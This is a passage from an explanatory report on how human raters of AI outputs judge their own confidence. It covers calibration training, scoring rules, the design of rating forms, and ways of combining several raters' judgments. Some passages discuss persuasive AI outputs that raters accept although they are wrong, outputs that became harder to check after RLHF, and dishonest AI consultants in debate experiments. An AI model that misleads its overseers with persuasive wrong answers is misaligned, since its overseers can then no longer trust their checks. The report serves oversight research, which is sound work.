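|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback, hard slides | 56%, 58% | 19, 11 points | 0.048, 0.039 |
| Calibration feedback, easy slides | 73%, 75% | 4, −2 points | 0.106, 0.116 |
| Lecture, hard slides | 57%, 71% | 18, 18 points | 0.054, 0.092 |
| Lecture, easy slides | 74%, 81% | 4, 11 points | 0.109, 0.141 |
| Control, hard slides | 58%, 60% | 19, 17 points | 0.055, 0.056 |
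| Control, easy slides | 75%, 79% | 5, 2 points | 0.112, 0.135 |

In Stone and Opel's study, calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not significantly improve discrimination. The lecture made students much better at telling the periods apart on the hard slides, but their confidence rose as much as their accuracy. On the easy slides, confidence rose from about 78% to 92%, twice as much as accuracy. A developer who teaches raters about a model's typical errors should therefore expect better verdicts but also check whether the raters have become too sure of them. Stone and Opel didn't test the two kinds of training together. They also gave the second test right after the training, and students could look at their graphs and notes during it.

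Some calibration training may do little more than lower people's confidence. Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course of three to four hours on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when they estimated cities' populations as ranges, because far too few of their "90% confident" ranges contained the true figure. But they were underconfident when they judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger.

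The course corrected much of the overconfidence but made the underconfidence worse. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel had no control group, so they can't rule out other causes. But a general loss of confidence fits both results better than an improved sense of when to be confident. The course materials focused on overconfidence and taught people to assume their answer was wrong and explain why. A similar course for raters could make them doubt plain, correct answers.

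### Short training for forecasters

The largest trials of probability training come from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team, competed in tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, then asked them for the probability of events such as Russia testing a long-range missile by a given date. The training took less than an hour and covered common biases, the difference between calibration and discrimination, and the use of base rates (how often similar events happened in the past).

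*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results over four years. It uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so its scores for yes-or-no questions are double those from the version used above.

| Year | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
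| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Trained forecasters kept their advantage until the end of each tournament, about nine months later. According to Chang and colleagues, other analyses of the tournaments found that training improved calibration and discrimination and reduced overconfidence. The training worked better than calibration feedback did in the art experiment, perhaps because the course also taught people how to form a forecast.

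Raters of AI outputs might gain less from training than the forecasters did. Forecasters could revise their probabilities as news came in, and trained forecasters did so more often (in the third year, they made 4.3 forecasts per question, against 1.9 for untrained forecasters). In the first year, part of the training's benefit came from these extra forecasts, whereas raters normally enter only one verdict. The volunteer forecasters were also unusual, since about two-thirds had some postgraduate education. The analysis left out anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer.

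It isn't clear which part of the course helped. In the first year, a different course, on imagining best and worst cases, worked as well as the one on probability. In the fourth year, forecasters did better when they reported using comparison classes (groups of similar past events), but they chose when to use them and may have picked easier questions. Raters could easily use the same technique if developers told them how often the model had been wrong on similar questions.

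A smaller study found gains from even less training. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy.

### What warnings can do

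The easiest intervention is to warn raters that fluent answers may be wrong. Reviewing earlier research, Chang and colleagues describe only informing people about biases as the least effective way to correct them.

Warning people about overconfidence can also make them underconfident. The eight experts in the retest knew that people are usually overconfident, and all eight were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the experts had overcorrected. The experts adjusted their confidence to difficulty better than the other groups did, but they also knew more of the answers, so awareness of the bias may not be the reason.

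The illustrative model of persuasion shows why a warning is hard to evaluate. Suppose a warning makes raters subtract 1 from x for every output they read, where x is their overall impression of how right the output seems. The table shows the effect on persuasive outputs (b = 1) and plain ones (b = 0), with d = 1 as before.

| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
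| Persuasive outputs, no warning | 69% | 93% | 62% |
| Persuasive outputs, warning | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Plain outputs, no warning | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Plain outputs, warning | 7% | 31% | 62% |

In the first case, the warning cancels out the effect of persuasion. In the second, raters reject most of the right outputs, and accuracy falls by as much as it rose in the first. The warning would look successful in both cases if a trial tested people only on wrong outputs. But it doesn't help raters tell right outputs from wrong ones in either case, because it shifts their judgment of every output by the same amount.

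In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who read arguments for both answers similarly caught more of the model's errors without becoming significantly more accurate overall. Raters who become generally suspicious of a model that is usually right will lose about as much accuracy by rejecting correct answers as they gain by catching errors, or more.

An instruction can improve discrimination only if it points raters to something that differs between right and wrong outputs. Khan and colleagues gave such an instruction when they told judges to trust only quotations that software had verified.

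### Selecting raters by agreement

Developers can also choose better raters instead of improving the ones they have. Khan and colleagues selected 21 judges from 30 candidates by how often the candidates agreed with each other and by the quality of their explanations, without using the right answers. They were studying a method for questions whose answers nobody knows, so using an answer key to select judges would have given those judges an advantage that real overseers would lack.

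Agreement identifies good raters only under certain conditions. Take an item with two possible verdicts, on which other raters are right with probability p and a candidate is right with probability q. If their errors on that item are independent, the chance that the candidate agrees with another rater is

agreement = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Selecting raters for agreement with the others favours better raters on items that most people judge correctly. On items that fool most people, better raters agree with the others less often, so the same selection favours worse raters.

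A few such items can be enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose that a quarter of the test consists of persuasive wrong answers.

| | Ordinary rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Right on plain items | 90% | 90% |
| Right on persuasive wrong answers | 30% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 87.5% |
| Agreement with another ordinary rater | 76% | 71% |

A developer who kept the raters with the highest agreement would drop the careful rater. The remaining raters would then agree more often, which could look like evidence that the selection had worked.

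The risk of selecting raters who had been fooled was probably small in the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, where judges were right 88% of the time. It would be much greater with the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, because raters accepted most of the wrong answers after RLHF.

Grading raters' explanations may reduce the risk, because a good explanation cites evidence that someone else can check. But without an answer key, the grader is also judging persuasive text. In Wu's experiment, people wrote justifications just as long for choices they had not made as for their real ones.

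A developer with gold items could select raters by their calibration instead. People seem to differ enough for this to be worthwhile. Among the 12 untrained people in the retest, calibration error ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0339, and the best of them did better than the trained group's average of 0.0055. Each answered 500 questions, so luck can't explain most of that range, although the test's difficulty may have suited some people better than others.

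### The shortage of gold items

Training raters with calibration feedback and selecting them by their calibration both require gold items, which are questions with known answers. These are easiest to get where raters need the least help. A developer can quickly collect thousands of arithmetic problems and questions about well-documented facts, but persuasive errors do more harm on questions that take an expert days to settle or that experts still dispute.

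Training raters on easy gold items could leave them badly overconfident on hard ones. Suppose raters learn to be perfectly calibrated on items they get right 90% of the time, then move to items they get right 60% of the time. If their average confidence falls by only 0.3 points for each point of lost accuracy, as it did for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained participants, it will drop 9 points to 81%, leaving them overconfident by 21 points. Even at the experts' rate of 0.6, they would be overconfident by 12 points.

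Developers can make gold items that are hard for raters but not for themselves, as the debate experiments do by hiding the story from the judge. They could also give raters ten minutes to judge an answer that a specialist has spent a day checking, or have a model argue for an answer known to be wrong. But planted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes by itself.

Gold items also go out of date as the model changes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, outputs were harder to check after RLHF, so raters who had learned how often they were right on earlier outputs would have been overconfident about the later ones. To keep the feedback accurate, a developer would need new gold items from each new version of the model.

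## How the way confidence is asked for changes the answer

The rating form matters a great deal because the same belief can produce quite different confidence numbers on different scales. A developer can change the form without gold items, unlike calibration training, which needs a steady supply of them.

### Response scales

Suppose three raters have each judged an AI output. One is guessing, one is 90% sure and one is certain. The table shows what they would enter on five kinds of scale if they answered honestly and rounded to the nearest option.

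| Scale | Guessing | 90% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Khan and colleagues: 5% to 95% in steps of 5, without 50% | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| Carro and colleagues: 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident") | 0 or 50 | 80 or 90 | 100 |
| Verbal labels: not, fairly or very confident | not confident | fairly or very confident | very confident |
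| Strength of preference | about the same, or slightly better | slightly to much better | slightly to much better |

The five-step scale is quick to use and separates raters who feel certain from those who only lean towards a verdict, but it is too coarse to measure calibration well. If a perfectly calibrated rater's beliefs range evenly from 50% to 100%, every belief above 87.5% becomes a rating of 100%, yet the rater is right on only about 94% of those items. Rounding alone makes them look overconfident by 6 points at the top of the scale and underconfident by 6 points when they choose "unsure".

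Khan and colleagues used a finer scale. Their judges divided 100% between the two answers in steps of five points. They could not enter 50%, so they always had to favour one answer, and a judge with no idea had to give it at least 55%. That makes pure guesses look overconfident by 5 points, while the 95% limit makes judges who are rightly certain look underconfident. Between those extremes, researchers can compare the ratings directly with accuracy.

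The scale Carro and colleagues used can show whether someone's confidence rose or fell, but not exactly how overconfident they were, because, as described earlier, it is unclear what a rating of 0 means.

Verbal labels have the same problem and offer fewer levels. A developer can use gold items to measure how often "very confident" verdicts are right, but the result applies only to that task. When Gill and Bramley's examiners were very confident, they were right far more often on some tasks than on others.

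Strength of preference, as explained earlier, isn't a measure of confidence at all.

### Rules that reward honest confidence

A good scale doesn't help if raters gain by exaggerating. Suppose a rater believes their verdict has a probability p of being right, and reports q. The simplest scheme would pay them q points if they are right and 1 − q if they are wrong. Their expected pay would be

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

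For any p above 50%, this keeps rising as q rises, so a rater who is 60% sure does best by claiming 100%.

A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. The quadratic rule, which the Brier score uses, charges the squared distance between the report and the outcome. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The rater's choice of q doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when q equals p and grows as the rater overstates or understates p, so reporting p honestly gives the lowest expected penalty.

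The logarithmic rule gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability that the rater assigned to the right answer. The expected score is

p × log₂ q + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − q)

As q increases, the expected score changes at a rate proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). This expression is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score peaks at q = p.

Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic rule and subtracted 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who is really 90% sure and reports 90% scores, before that deduction,

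0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47

on average. Reporting 99% instead gives

0.9 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.01 = −0.68

The exaggeration raises the score slightly in the nine cases out of ten where the judge is right, but lowers it much more in the tenth, from −3.3 to −6.6. The deduction for rounds doesn't affect this comparison, because it is already fixed when the judge enters a final probability.

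The logarithmic rule penalizes this exaggeration much more than the quadratic rule does, so it gives judges a much stronger reason not to claim near-certainty lightly. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest report of 90% scores 0.53 more on average than a report of 50%, and claiming 99% instead loses 39% of that advantage. Under the quadratic rule, the same claim loses only 5%. However, the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for a wrong answer at 100%, so a single typing mistake could ruin a judge's average.

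Michael and colleagues also used their scoring to influence when judges stopped, deducting 0.05 for each round. They chose that amount because a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two points. But a judge who expects the next round to raise their confidence on average should already have raised it. Another round can be worth the deduction when it could move their confidence in either direction. If it were equally likely to move a judge from 90% up or down by the same amount, it would have to move them by seven or eight points to offset the deduction. The deduction may therefore have discouraged more rounds than the researchers intended. The researchers suggest that judges also stopped early because judging another round took time and effort.

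Judges entered a probability at every turn, and the debaters could see them all, but only the last one was scored. The paper argues that judges had no reason to misreport the earlier ones, but this would follow only if those had been scored too. A judge might have feigned doubt to draw out more evidence. The calibration curves include these earlier probabilities, so the curves may make judges look less confident than they were.

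### A bonus that rewarded claims of certainty

The raters who judged programs for Wen and colleagues earned a bonus that depended on both their verdict and their confidence. With 100% confidence, they earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. With 75%, they earned $4 or $2. "Unsure" always paid $2. For a rater whose verdict has a probability p of being right, the expected payments are

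100% confidence: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

75% confidence: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

unsure: 2

Claiming certainty pays more on average than claiming 75% whenever the rater's verdict has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. A rater's preferred verdict always has at least a 50% chance, so claiming certainty always pays best on average, even when the rater is only guessing. Claiming 75% also never pays less than answering "unsure", whatever the outcome.

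A quadratic scheme that paid $9 minus $8 times the squared error could have kept the $9 and $1 payments at the top of the scale and still rewarded honesty. A rating of 75% would then earn $8.50 if correct and $4.50 if wrong, and "unsure" would earn $7 either way. The table compares the expected payments.

| Belief that the verdict is right | 100%, either scheme | 75%, actual | Unsure, actual | 75%, quadratic | Unsure, quadratic |
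|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $6.50 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | $7.50 | $7.00 |
| 90% | $8.20 | $3.80 | $2.00 | $8.10 | $7.00 |

Under the quadratic scheme, raters earn most by choosing the option nearest to their belief. But Wen and colleagues had reason to avoid this scheme, because it pays $7 to someone who clicks "unsure" without reading the program. It also gives raters less reason to work hard, since going from a guess to certainty raises expected pay by only $2, compared with $4 under the actual scheme. Wen and colleagues warn that their own rule is not proper.

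The confidence data still have some value. Raters often chose 75% for programs, although someone who was 75% sure gave up $3.50 in expected pay by saying so. They may not have worked out the best strategy, or may have wanted to avoid the $1 payment. Either way, they had no financial reason to understate their confidence, so a rating of 75% probably reflects real doubt. Ratings of 100% are harder to interpret, because some raters may have been certain while others wanted the larger bonus.

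A calibration curve for the programming task would therefore probably exaggerate how overconfident raters felt. Comparisons between programs written before and after RLHF are more reliable, because the same bonus applied to both.

For the reading questions, raters earned $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50 otherwise, whatever confidence they stated, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence or to report it carefully. The bonus for certainty, which only the programming raters received, therefore can't explain the increase in wrong answers approved at 100% confidence.

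### How judges misread a proper rule

Khan and colleagues tried a proper scoring rule, but it confused their judges. During the training week, judges saw the right answer after each question and an overall score based on the quadratic rule. Many concluded that they could best raise their score by giving the maximum confidence every time.

The mistake is understandable, because someone who watches the score after each question will usually see exaggeration rewarded. If a judge who is right on 80% of questions enters 95% instead of 80%, their penalty is 0.04 lower on four questions out of five. On the fifth it is 0.26 higher, which more than cancels the gains. The training questions also came from an easy set, so large penalties would have been rarer than in the main experiment.

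The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence, and had them play an online calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus before the main experiments. The game took one to two hours, paid at the normal wage of $35 an hour. These judges were later underconfident in debates, but no group skipped the game, so it's unclear whether playing it made them more cautious.

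A proper scoring rule works only if raters understand it and care about their expected score. Showing raters the possible scores for each report may be clearer than showing a running total. Judges in the sessions run by Michael and colleagues saw their possible scores in advance, so before entering 99% they knew how much a mistake would lower their score. But the leaderboard may have discouraged honest reports. A judge who wanted to finish first and had only a few sessions left could reasonably gamble on extreme probabilities, because a lucky run at 99% scores higher than an equally lucky run at 90%.

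Financial incentives would not necessarily have helped either. Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores. Only the programming raters received a bonus that depended on their stated confidence, and it rewarded exaggeration.

Raters can also sincerely overestimate how much they know, and a proper scoring rule does not correct this, because they have no reason to lower their stated confidence until they learn their results. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reviews earlier experiments in which people were typically right on about 75% of the answers they gave 90% confidence. They were wrong on about 20% of the answers they called certain, and were willing to bet money on them.

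### Recording an answer before reading the AI's

Asking raters for a probability before they read the AI's argument makes it possible to measure how much the argument changes their confidence. Michael and colleagues asked for one before the debaters' opening statements, and Carro and colleagues also recorded judges' first answers. A baseline makes a vague scale more useful, because a rise of ten points means confidence grew even if nobody knows what the starting number meant. It also separates what judges already knew from what they learned in the session.

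These experiments can't show whether the extra step improves calibration, because every judge took it. It could help or hurt. Raters who have already chosen an answer can compare it with the AI's, and may notice a disagreement they would otherwise have missed. But they may also look mainly for evidence that supports their own answer. In the QuALITY sessions, the first probability could hardly have had either effect, since nearly all the judges began close to 50%.

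How long raters need to produce their own answer first depends on the task. Choosing between two listed answers takes a few seconds, but writing a program before judging the model's could easily take longer than the ten minutes Wen and colleagues allowed for the whole evaluation. A quicker version would ask raters how often they expect the model to get this kind of problem right. That wouldn't test their own knowledge, but it would give them a starting probability to adjust as they read.

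A developer could answer the question fairly easily by asking a random half of raters for a first answer and comparing the two groups on gold items. The test would need both outputs that agree with raters' first answers and outputs that contradict them, because any benefit or harm from asking probably depends on which kind raters see.

### Listing reasons against one's verdict

The best evidence for changing the form comes from Koriat and colleagues, who used general-knowledge questions. They suspected that people become overconfident because they notice evidence for their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it.

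In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten two-option questions, giving a probability from 50% to 100% that their choice was right. They then answered ten more, but before choosing, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. The researchers could use the answers of 68 people. Listing reasons clearly improved calibration. People were right more often and less confident, and the remaining overconfidence was mostly at probabilities of 90% and above.

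This procedure took about three minutes per question, and some people in the first session found the timing annoying. It also had people think for longer, consider both answers and rate their evidence, and any of these changes might have helped.

A second experiment, with 200 people, separated some of these possibilities. Everyone answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote one or two short reasons, and then gave a probability. One group wrote the best reason for their choice, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

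Only the group that wrote a reason against their choice improved significantly. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference to any measure, probably because people already think of one when they decide how sure they are. Writing both gave a small improvement that could have been due to chance. A single contrary reason also helped less than the full list in the first experiment. Across all three groups, calibration error (the "reliability" part of the Brier score) averaged about 0.015 on the ordinary questions and 0.011 on the questions with reasons. Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, because there was no steady gain from one set of ten questions to the next within either half.

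The third group's result was unexpected, because if a contrary reason helps and a supporting one does no harm, asking for both should have worked as well. Koriat and colleagues found that the contrary reasons this group wrote were often only qualifications of the supporting ones. A rating form with boxes for "strengths" and "weaknesses" might have the same problem. It is harder to answer with a minor reservation when the form asks for the best reason why the verdict could be wrong.

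People found it difficult to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked to do so, because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. The improvement remained significant with these people included. Still, a developer who added such a question would have to read some of the answers to check that raters were answering it.

Raters write explanations in several of the experiments on AI outputs. Khan and colleagues required one with every judgement, and Wen and colleagues' form had a box labelled "Your reason". These explanations help researchers understand mistakes, but they resemble the supporting reasons that did not improve calibration. Persuasive text may make them even less useful, because the AI has already supplied a reason that the rater can copy. In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, confidence seemed to depend on the amount and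 strength of the evidence people had for their chosen answer, and a fluent argument supplies plenty of evidence.

Asking people why they might be wrong does not always improve their calibration. When researchers asked some lawyers why they might not achieve their goals in a case, the lawyers' calibration did not improve. Lawyers have a stake in their own cases, which raters usually don't, so the comparison is imperfect. The commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested used a similar technique, and the course seemed to lower people's confidence even where it was already too low.

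The volunteers in the 1980 experiments answered quiz questions and could search their memory for contrary facts, but raters of AI outputs may not know any. A rater who knows nothing about surgery may be unable to think of any reason why a surgical answer is wrong, and could take that as a sign that it is right.

Another person can supply the contrary case instead. *Known Unknowns* (2015) describes a group version in which one team member is assigned to argue for the alternative. Debate gives that job to a second AI system. Participants in the sessions run by Michael and colleagues advised judges with a single consultant to put together a story that supports the opposite answer and ask the consultant to disprove it. An honest consultant can then show what is wrong with the story, while a dishonest one has to search harder and may expose a lie. Asking only for evidence on the other side seemed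 less promising, because a dishonest consultant can reply that there isn't any. This advice came from discussions of past sessions, and nobody tested it.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compared three ways of prompting people about their confidence in AI-assisted decisions. The first asks them to "think the opposite", and the second asks what they would bet on their answer. The third shows them how their confidence compares with their results, both during a series of 20 decisions and in a summary after the batch. The researchers added the summary because people who see only live feedback may remember just their most recent confidence levels. All three prompts address people's confidence in their own decisions, and a rater's confidence in a verdict on someone else's answer may respond differently.

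### Separate ratings and evidence for each claim

Asking raters about polish and accuracy separately did not stop polish from influencing their judgements of accuracy in two studies, one by Hosking and colleagues on AI outputs and the other by Trüb and colleagues on children's stories.

Separate ratings still let a developer keep a rater's opinion of the style out of the correctness label, even if the style influenced the rater's judgment of correctness. They also let raters attach their confidence to a specific claim. A rater asked "How confident are you in this rating?" could be thinking of the facts, the style or the overall preference. The question "How likely is it that this answer contains no factual error?" refers only to the facts, which a specialist can check.

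The wording of the confidence question matters a lot for long outputs. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements and a rater is 98% sure of each. If errors in the statements are independent, the rater should be only 67% sure that the whole answer is error-free. A rater who enters 98% for the whole answer may have judged every statement well and still be overconfident by 31 points. Rating each statement separately avoids this, but would take ten minutes at half a minute per statement. Wen and colleagues asked only whether the whole output was correct, and suggest testing whether raters who give more detailed feedback would be harder to mislead.

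A stricter form would make raters point to evidence for every claim. Support for this approach is indirect. Quotations seemed to help the workers studied by Jain and colleagues and the judges in the QuALITY debates, but somebody else had found the quotations. Raters who must find their own evidence are likely to look for passages that agree with the output, as the people studied by Recchia and colleagues may have done.

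The quiz experiments suggest that it is better to ask raters where a contradiction would appear if a claim were false, and whether they looked there, than to ask for a source that supports the claim. Asking for a source is much like asking for a supporting reason, while asking about contradictions is closer to the request that improved calibration. Looking for contradictions also takes longer, because finding none is informative only after a reasonable search. Checking all 20 statements at two minutes each would take 40 minutes, whereas raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had three minutes for a reading question. A developer could limit the time needed by asking this only about the two or three claims that the conclusion depends on most.

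### An "I cannot tell" option

A rater who doesn't know the answer can do more harm by guessing than by admitting it. In the experiments on AI outputs, Wen and colleagues let raters answer "unsure", and Michael and colleagues let judges enter 50%. Khan and colleagues required a verdict every time, as did Carro and colleagues, although raters could still express doubt by giving a low confidence rating.

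Judges in the sessions run by Michael and colleagues would often have done better to enter 50% and stop at once, for a score of −1. Their average score was lower than that with a human consultant, as described earlier, with a GPT-4 consultant (−1.16), and in debates between copies of GPT-4 (−1.20). After their discussions, the participants advised judges who were learning little from an AI debater to consider stopping with low confidence.

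Judges could already answer 50%, and they were still too sure. An option to abstain helps only when raters notice that they can't judge an output, and persuasive text makes this harder to notice. The option should work better for outputs that are obviously beyond a rater's knowledge than for those that seem clear but are wrong.

An "unsure" option is more informative if raters also give their reason, and choosing from a list of three takes a few seconds. A rater may be at 50% because the evidence conflicts, because they ran out of time or because they don't know the subject. More time may help a rater who ran out of it, and a specialist may be able to judge a subject the rater doesn't know. Conflicting evidence may mean that the question has no clear answer.

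Payment determines how often raters abstain. Suppose a right verdict pays r, a wrong one w and an abstention u. A rater who wants to earn as much as possible will give a verdict only if

p > (u − w) / (r − w)

If a right verdict pays $4 and a wrong one pays $2, raters who are paid $2 to abstain should always guess, because a guess never pays less. To make them abstain whenever they are less than 80% sure, a developer would have to pay $3.60 for abstaining, which is 90% of the payment for a right answer. A rater could then earn $3.60 an item by abstaining on everything without reading it. Easy gold items would catch this, because an attentive rater has no reason to abstain on them.

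## Combining and correcting several raters' confidence

Even with a good rating form, a single rater will sometimes be sure of a wrong verdict. Developers often ask several people to judge the same output, so that the others can outvote a rater who is wrong. They need a rule for combining the ratings into one verdict and one confidence level. Most of these rules work best when raters make different mistakes, but a persuasive text can lead them all to make the same one.

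### Majority voting and shared errors

Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, because two correct raters outvote one mistaken one. But if an output is wrong and so persuasive that each rater has only a 40% chance of catching the error, the majority catches it 35% of the time. The panel then does worse than a single rater, and adding more raters widens the gap.

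| Raters | Plain outputs | Persuasive errors | All outputs, if a fifth are persuasive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this conclusion untenable for real groups, and describes a version in which voters' accuracy depends on circumstances they share, such as the evidence. A very large group is then right when those circumstances favour the truth, and half the time when they favour neither side, which limits its accuracy to 80% in the table. A developer who knew only the average accuracy of 64%, and assumed independent errors, would expect a majority of 11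 raters to be right 83% of the time and a majority of a thousand to be right almost always.

Shared errors also make agreement less informative. If every output were plain, three raters who agreed would be right 93% of the time. If a fifth of the outputs were persuasive errors, they would be right 82% of the time, and two-thirds of their unanimous mistakes would be on those persuasive errors.

Secret voting stops raters from influencing each other, but their votes still go wrong together if they have a common cause. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give the example of radiologists who all diagnose from one X-ray. If the image is poor, extra radiologists add little. Raters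 who read the same output have a similar problem, because an invented statistic that convinces one of them will probably convince the others.

Choosing diverse raters can reduce this problem if they catch different errors. Three people with different backgrounds but no knowledge of chemistry are likely to fall for the same chemical mistake. If one of the three raters facing the persuasive error is a chemist with an 80% chance of catching it, the majority is right 54% of the time instead of 35%. Giving raters different tasks would also leave their mistakes with fewer causes in common. One could read the answer, another could look up its sources, and a third could try to answer the question without seeing the answer.

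Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Adding raters from the same pool removes neither problem, although it reduces careless mistakes. Even when raters don't share errors, extra votes help more on some items than on others. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a study of people matching photographs of unfamiliar faces, found that combining decisions helped most on items that individuals got right about 70% of the time. Easy items left little room for improvement, and on items near 50% the combined decision was also close to chance.

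### Weighting votes by confidence

A majority vote treats a guess and a near-certainty alike. Confidence-weighted voting gives each vote a weight equal to the log-odds of the rater's stated confidence c:

w = ln(c / (1 − c))

The side with the larger total wins. The rule adds logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. If the winning side leads by D, the panel's confidence should be 1 / (1 + e^(−D)). The rule is optimal if raters are calibrated, their errors are independent and both verdicts were equally likely beforehand.

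If one rater is 90% sure of the wrong answer and two are 60% sure of the right one, the first has a log-odds weight of 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each, or 0.81 together. The panel therefore reports the wrong answer with 80% confidence, although a majority vote would have chosen the right one.

Suppose gold items now show that this rater is right only 65% of the time when they say 90%. Their weight falls to 0.62 and the other two raters outvote them, though the panel's confidence in the right answer is only 55%. The verdict changes solely because this rater's confidence was corrected, as all three raters still judge the output the same way they did before.

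Meyen and colleagues tested the rule under nearly ideal conditions. Groups of three students watched rapid sequences of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. Each student saw a different sequence from the same coin, so their evidence was independent, and people's confidence is known to be fairly well calibrated in this task. Weighted voting on their individual answers was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% for majority voting. Developers should expect a smaller gap, because the researchers designed half the trials so that a confident individual ought to outweigh an unsure majority. The study also had only seven groups.

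Adding log-odds can produce far too much confidence when raters share evidence. If three raters each report 70%, the sum gives 93%, which is correct if each has found a separate reason for the verdict. If all three are reacting to the same paragraph, they share one reason, and averaging the log-odds, which gives 70%, is closer to the truth. Most panels fall somewhere between these two cases.

Shared background knowledge causes the same trouble. Suppose three raters know that a model is right 75% of the time, learn nothing from an output and sensibly enter 75%. Adding their log-odds gives 96%, because the sum counts the same base rate three times. With w₀ for the log-odds of the base rate, and each w measured towards the output being right, the corrected total is

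w₀ + Σᵢ (wᵢ − w₀)

which returns 75% in this case. The correction removes the double counting of the base rate but not of the persuasive paragraph.

A confidence of 100% has infinite weight, so one careless click could outvote any number of other raters. On the five-step scale that Wen and colleagues used, every rater who felt about 90% sure would have chosen 100%. A developer has to cap such ratings or replace them with how often they are correct on gold items.

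### Correcting confidence with gold items

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the one that gold items suggest it stands for. The simplest method is a lookup table of how often a rater was right at each level. A fitted curve uses the data more efficiently, because each answer helps to estimate the whole scale. If L is the log-odds a rater gives to the output being right, one common choice is

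L* = α + β × L

A value of β below 1 pulls exaggerated ratings towards 50%. With α = 0 and β = 0.28, a stated 90% becomes 65%. The other parameter, α, moves every rating in the same direction, as persuasion does in the illustrative model used earlier. If persuasion adds 1 to the log-odds, the right correction is α = −1 and β = 1. This lowers a rater's 73% confidence that an output is right to 50%, but raises 73% confidence that an output is wrong to 88%. A developer who fits the curve to confidence in the verdict, without separating acceptances from rejections, would miss this difference and might lower both.

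The number of gold items needed depends on the decision. Suppose a rater makes 40 judgements at 90% confidence and gets 26 right. Their true accuracy at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. This is enough to reject 90%, but not to settle the vote described above. There, the two raters at 60% should win only if the confident rater's true accuracy is below 69%. Reliably telling 65% from 69% would take about 500 judgements at that level of confidence.

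Few developers can collect that many judgements from each rater. They can instead fit one curve to the whole group, but this applies the same correction to overconfident and underconfident raters. The group's judgements also provide less information than their number suggests, because raters often make the same mistakes. Twenty raters who each judge the same 25 gold items produce 500 judgements, but if nearly everyone is confidently wrong about three of those items, the high-confidence end of the curve depends on three outputs.

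A compromise is to start from the group's record and adjust it using each person's own results. If the whole group is right 78% of the time when they say "90%", and the developer counts that as 40 extra judgements, the rater with 26 correct out of 40 gets an estimate of 71.5%. That rater's weight is then 0.92, which is enough to outvote the other two after all. Because the winning answer depends on a statistical choice that no rater would know about, it is sensible to treat the output as undecided.

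Developers can also combine the ratings first and then recalibrate the result, which needs only one curve. This worked in the DiagnosUs experiment described at the beginning, though the data those workers labelled weren't meant to persuade them.

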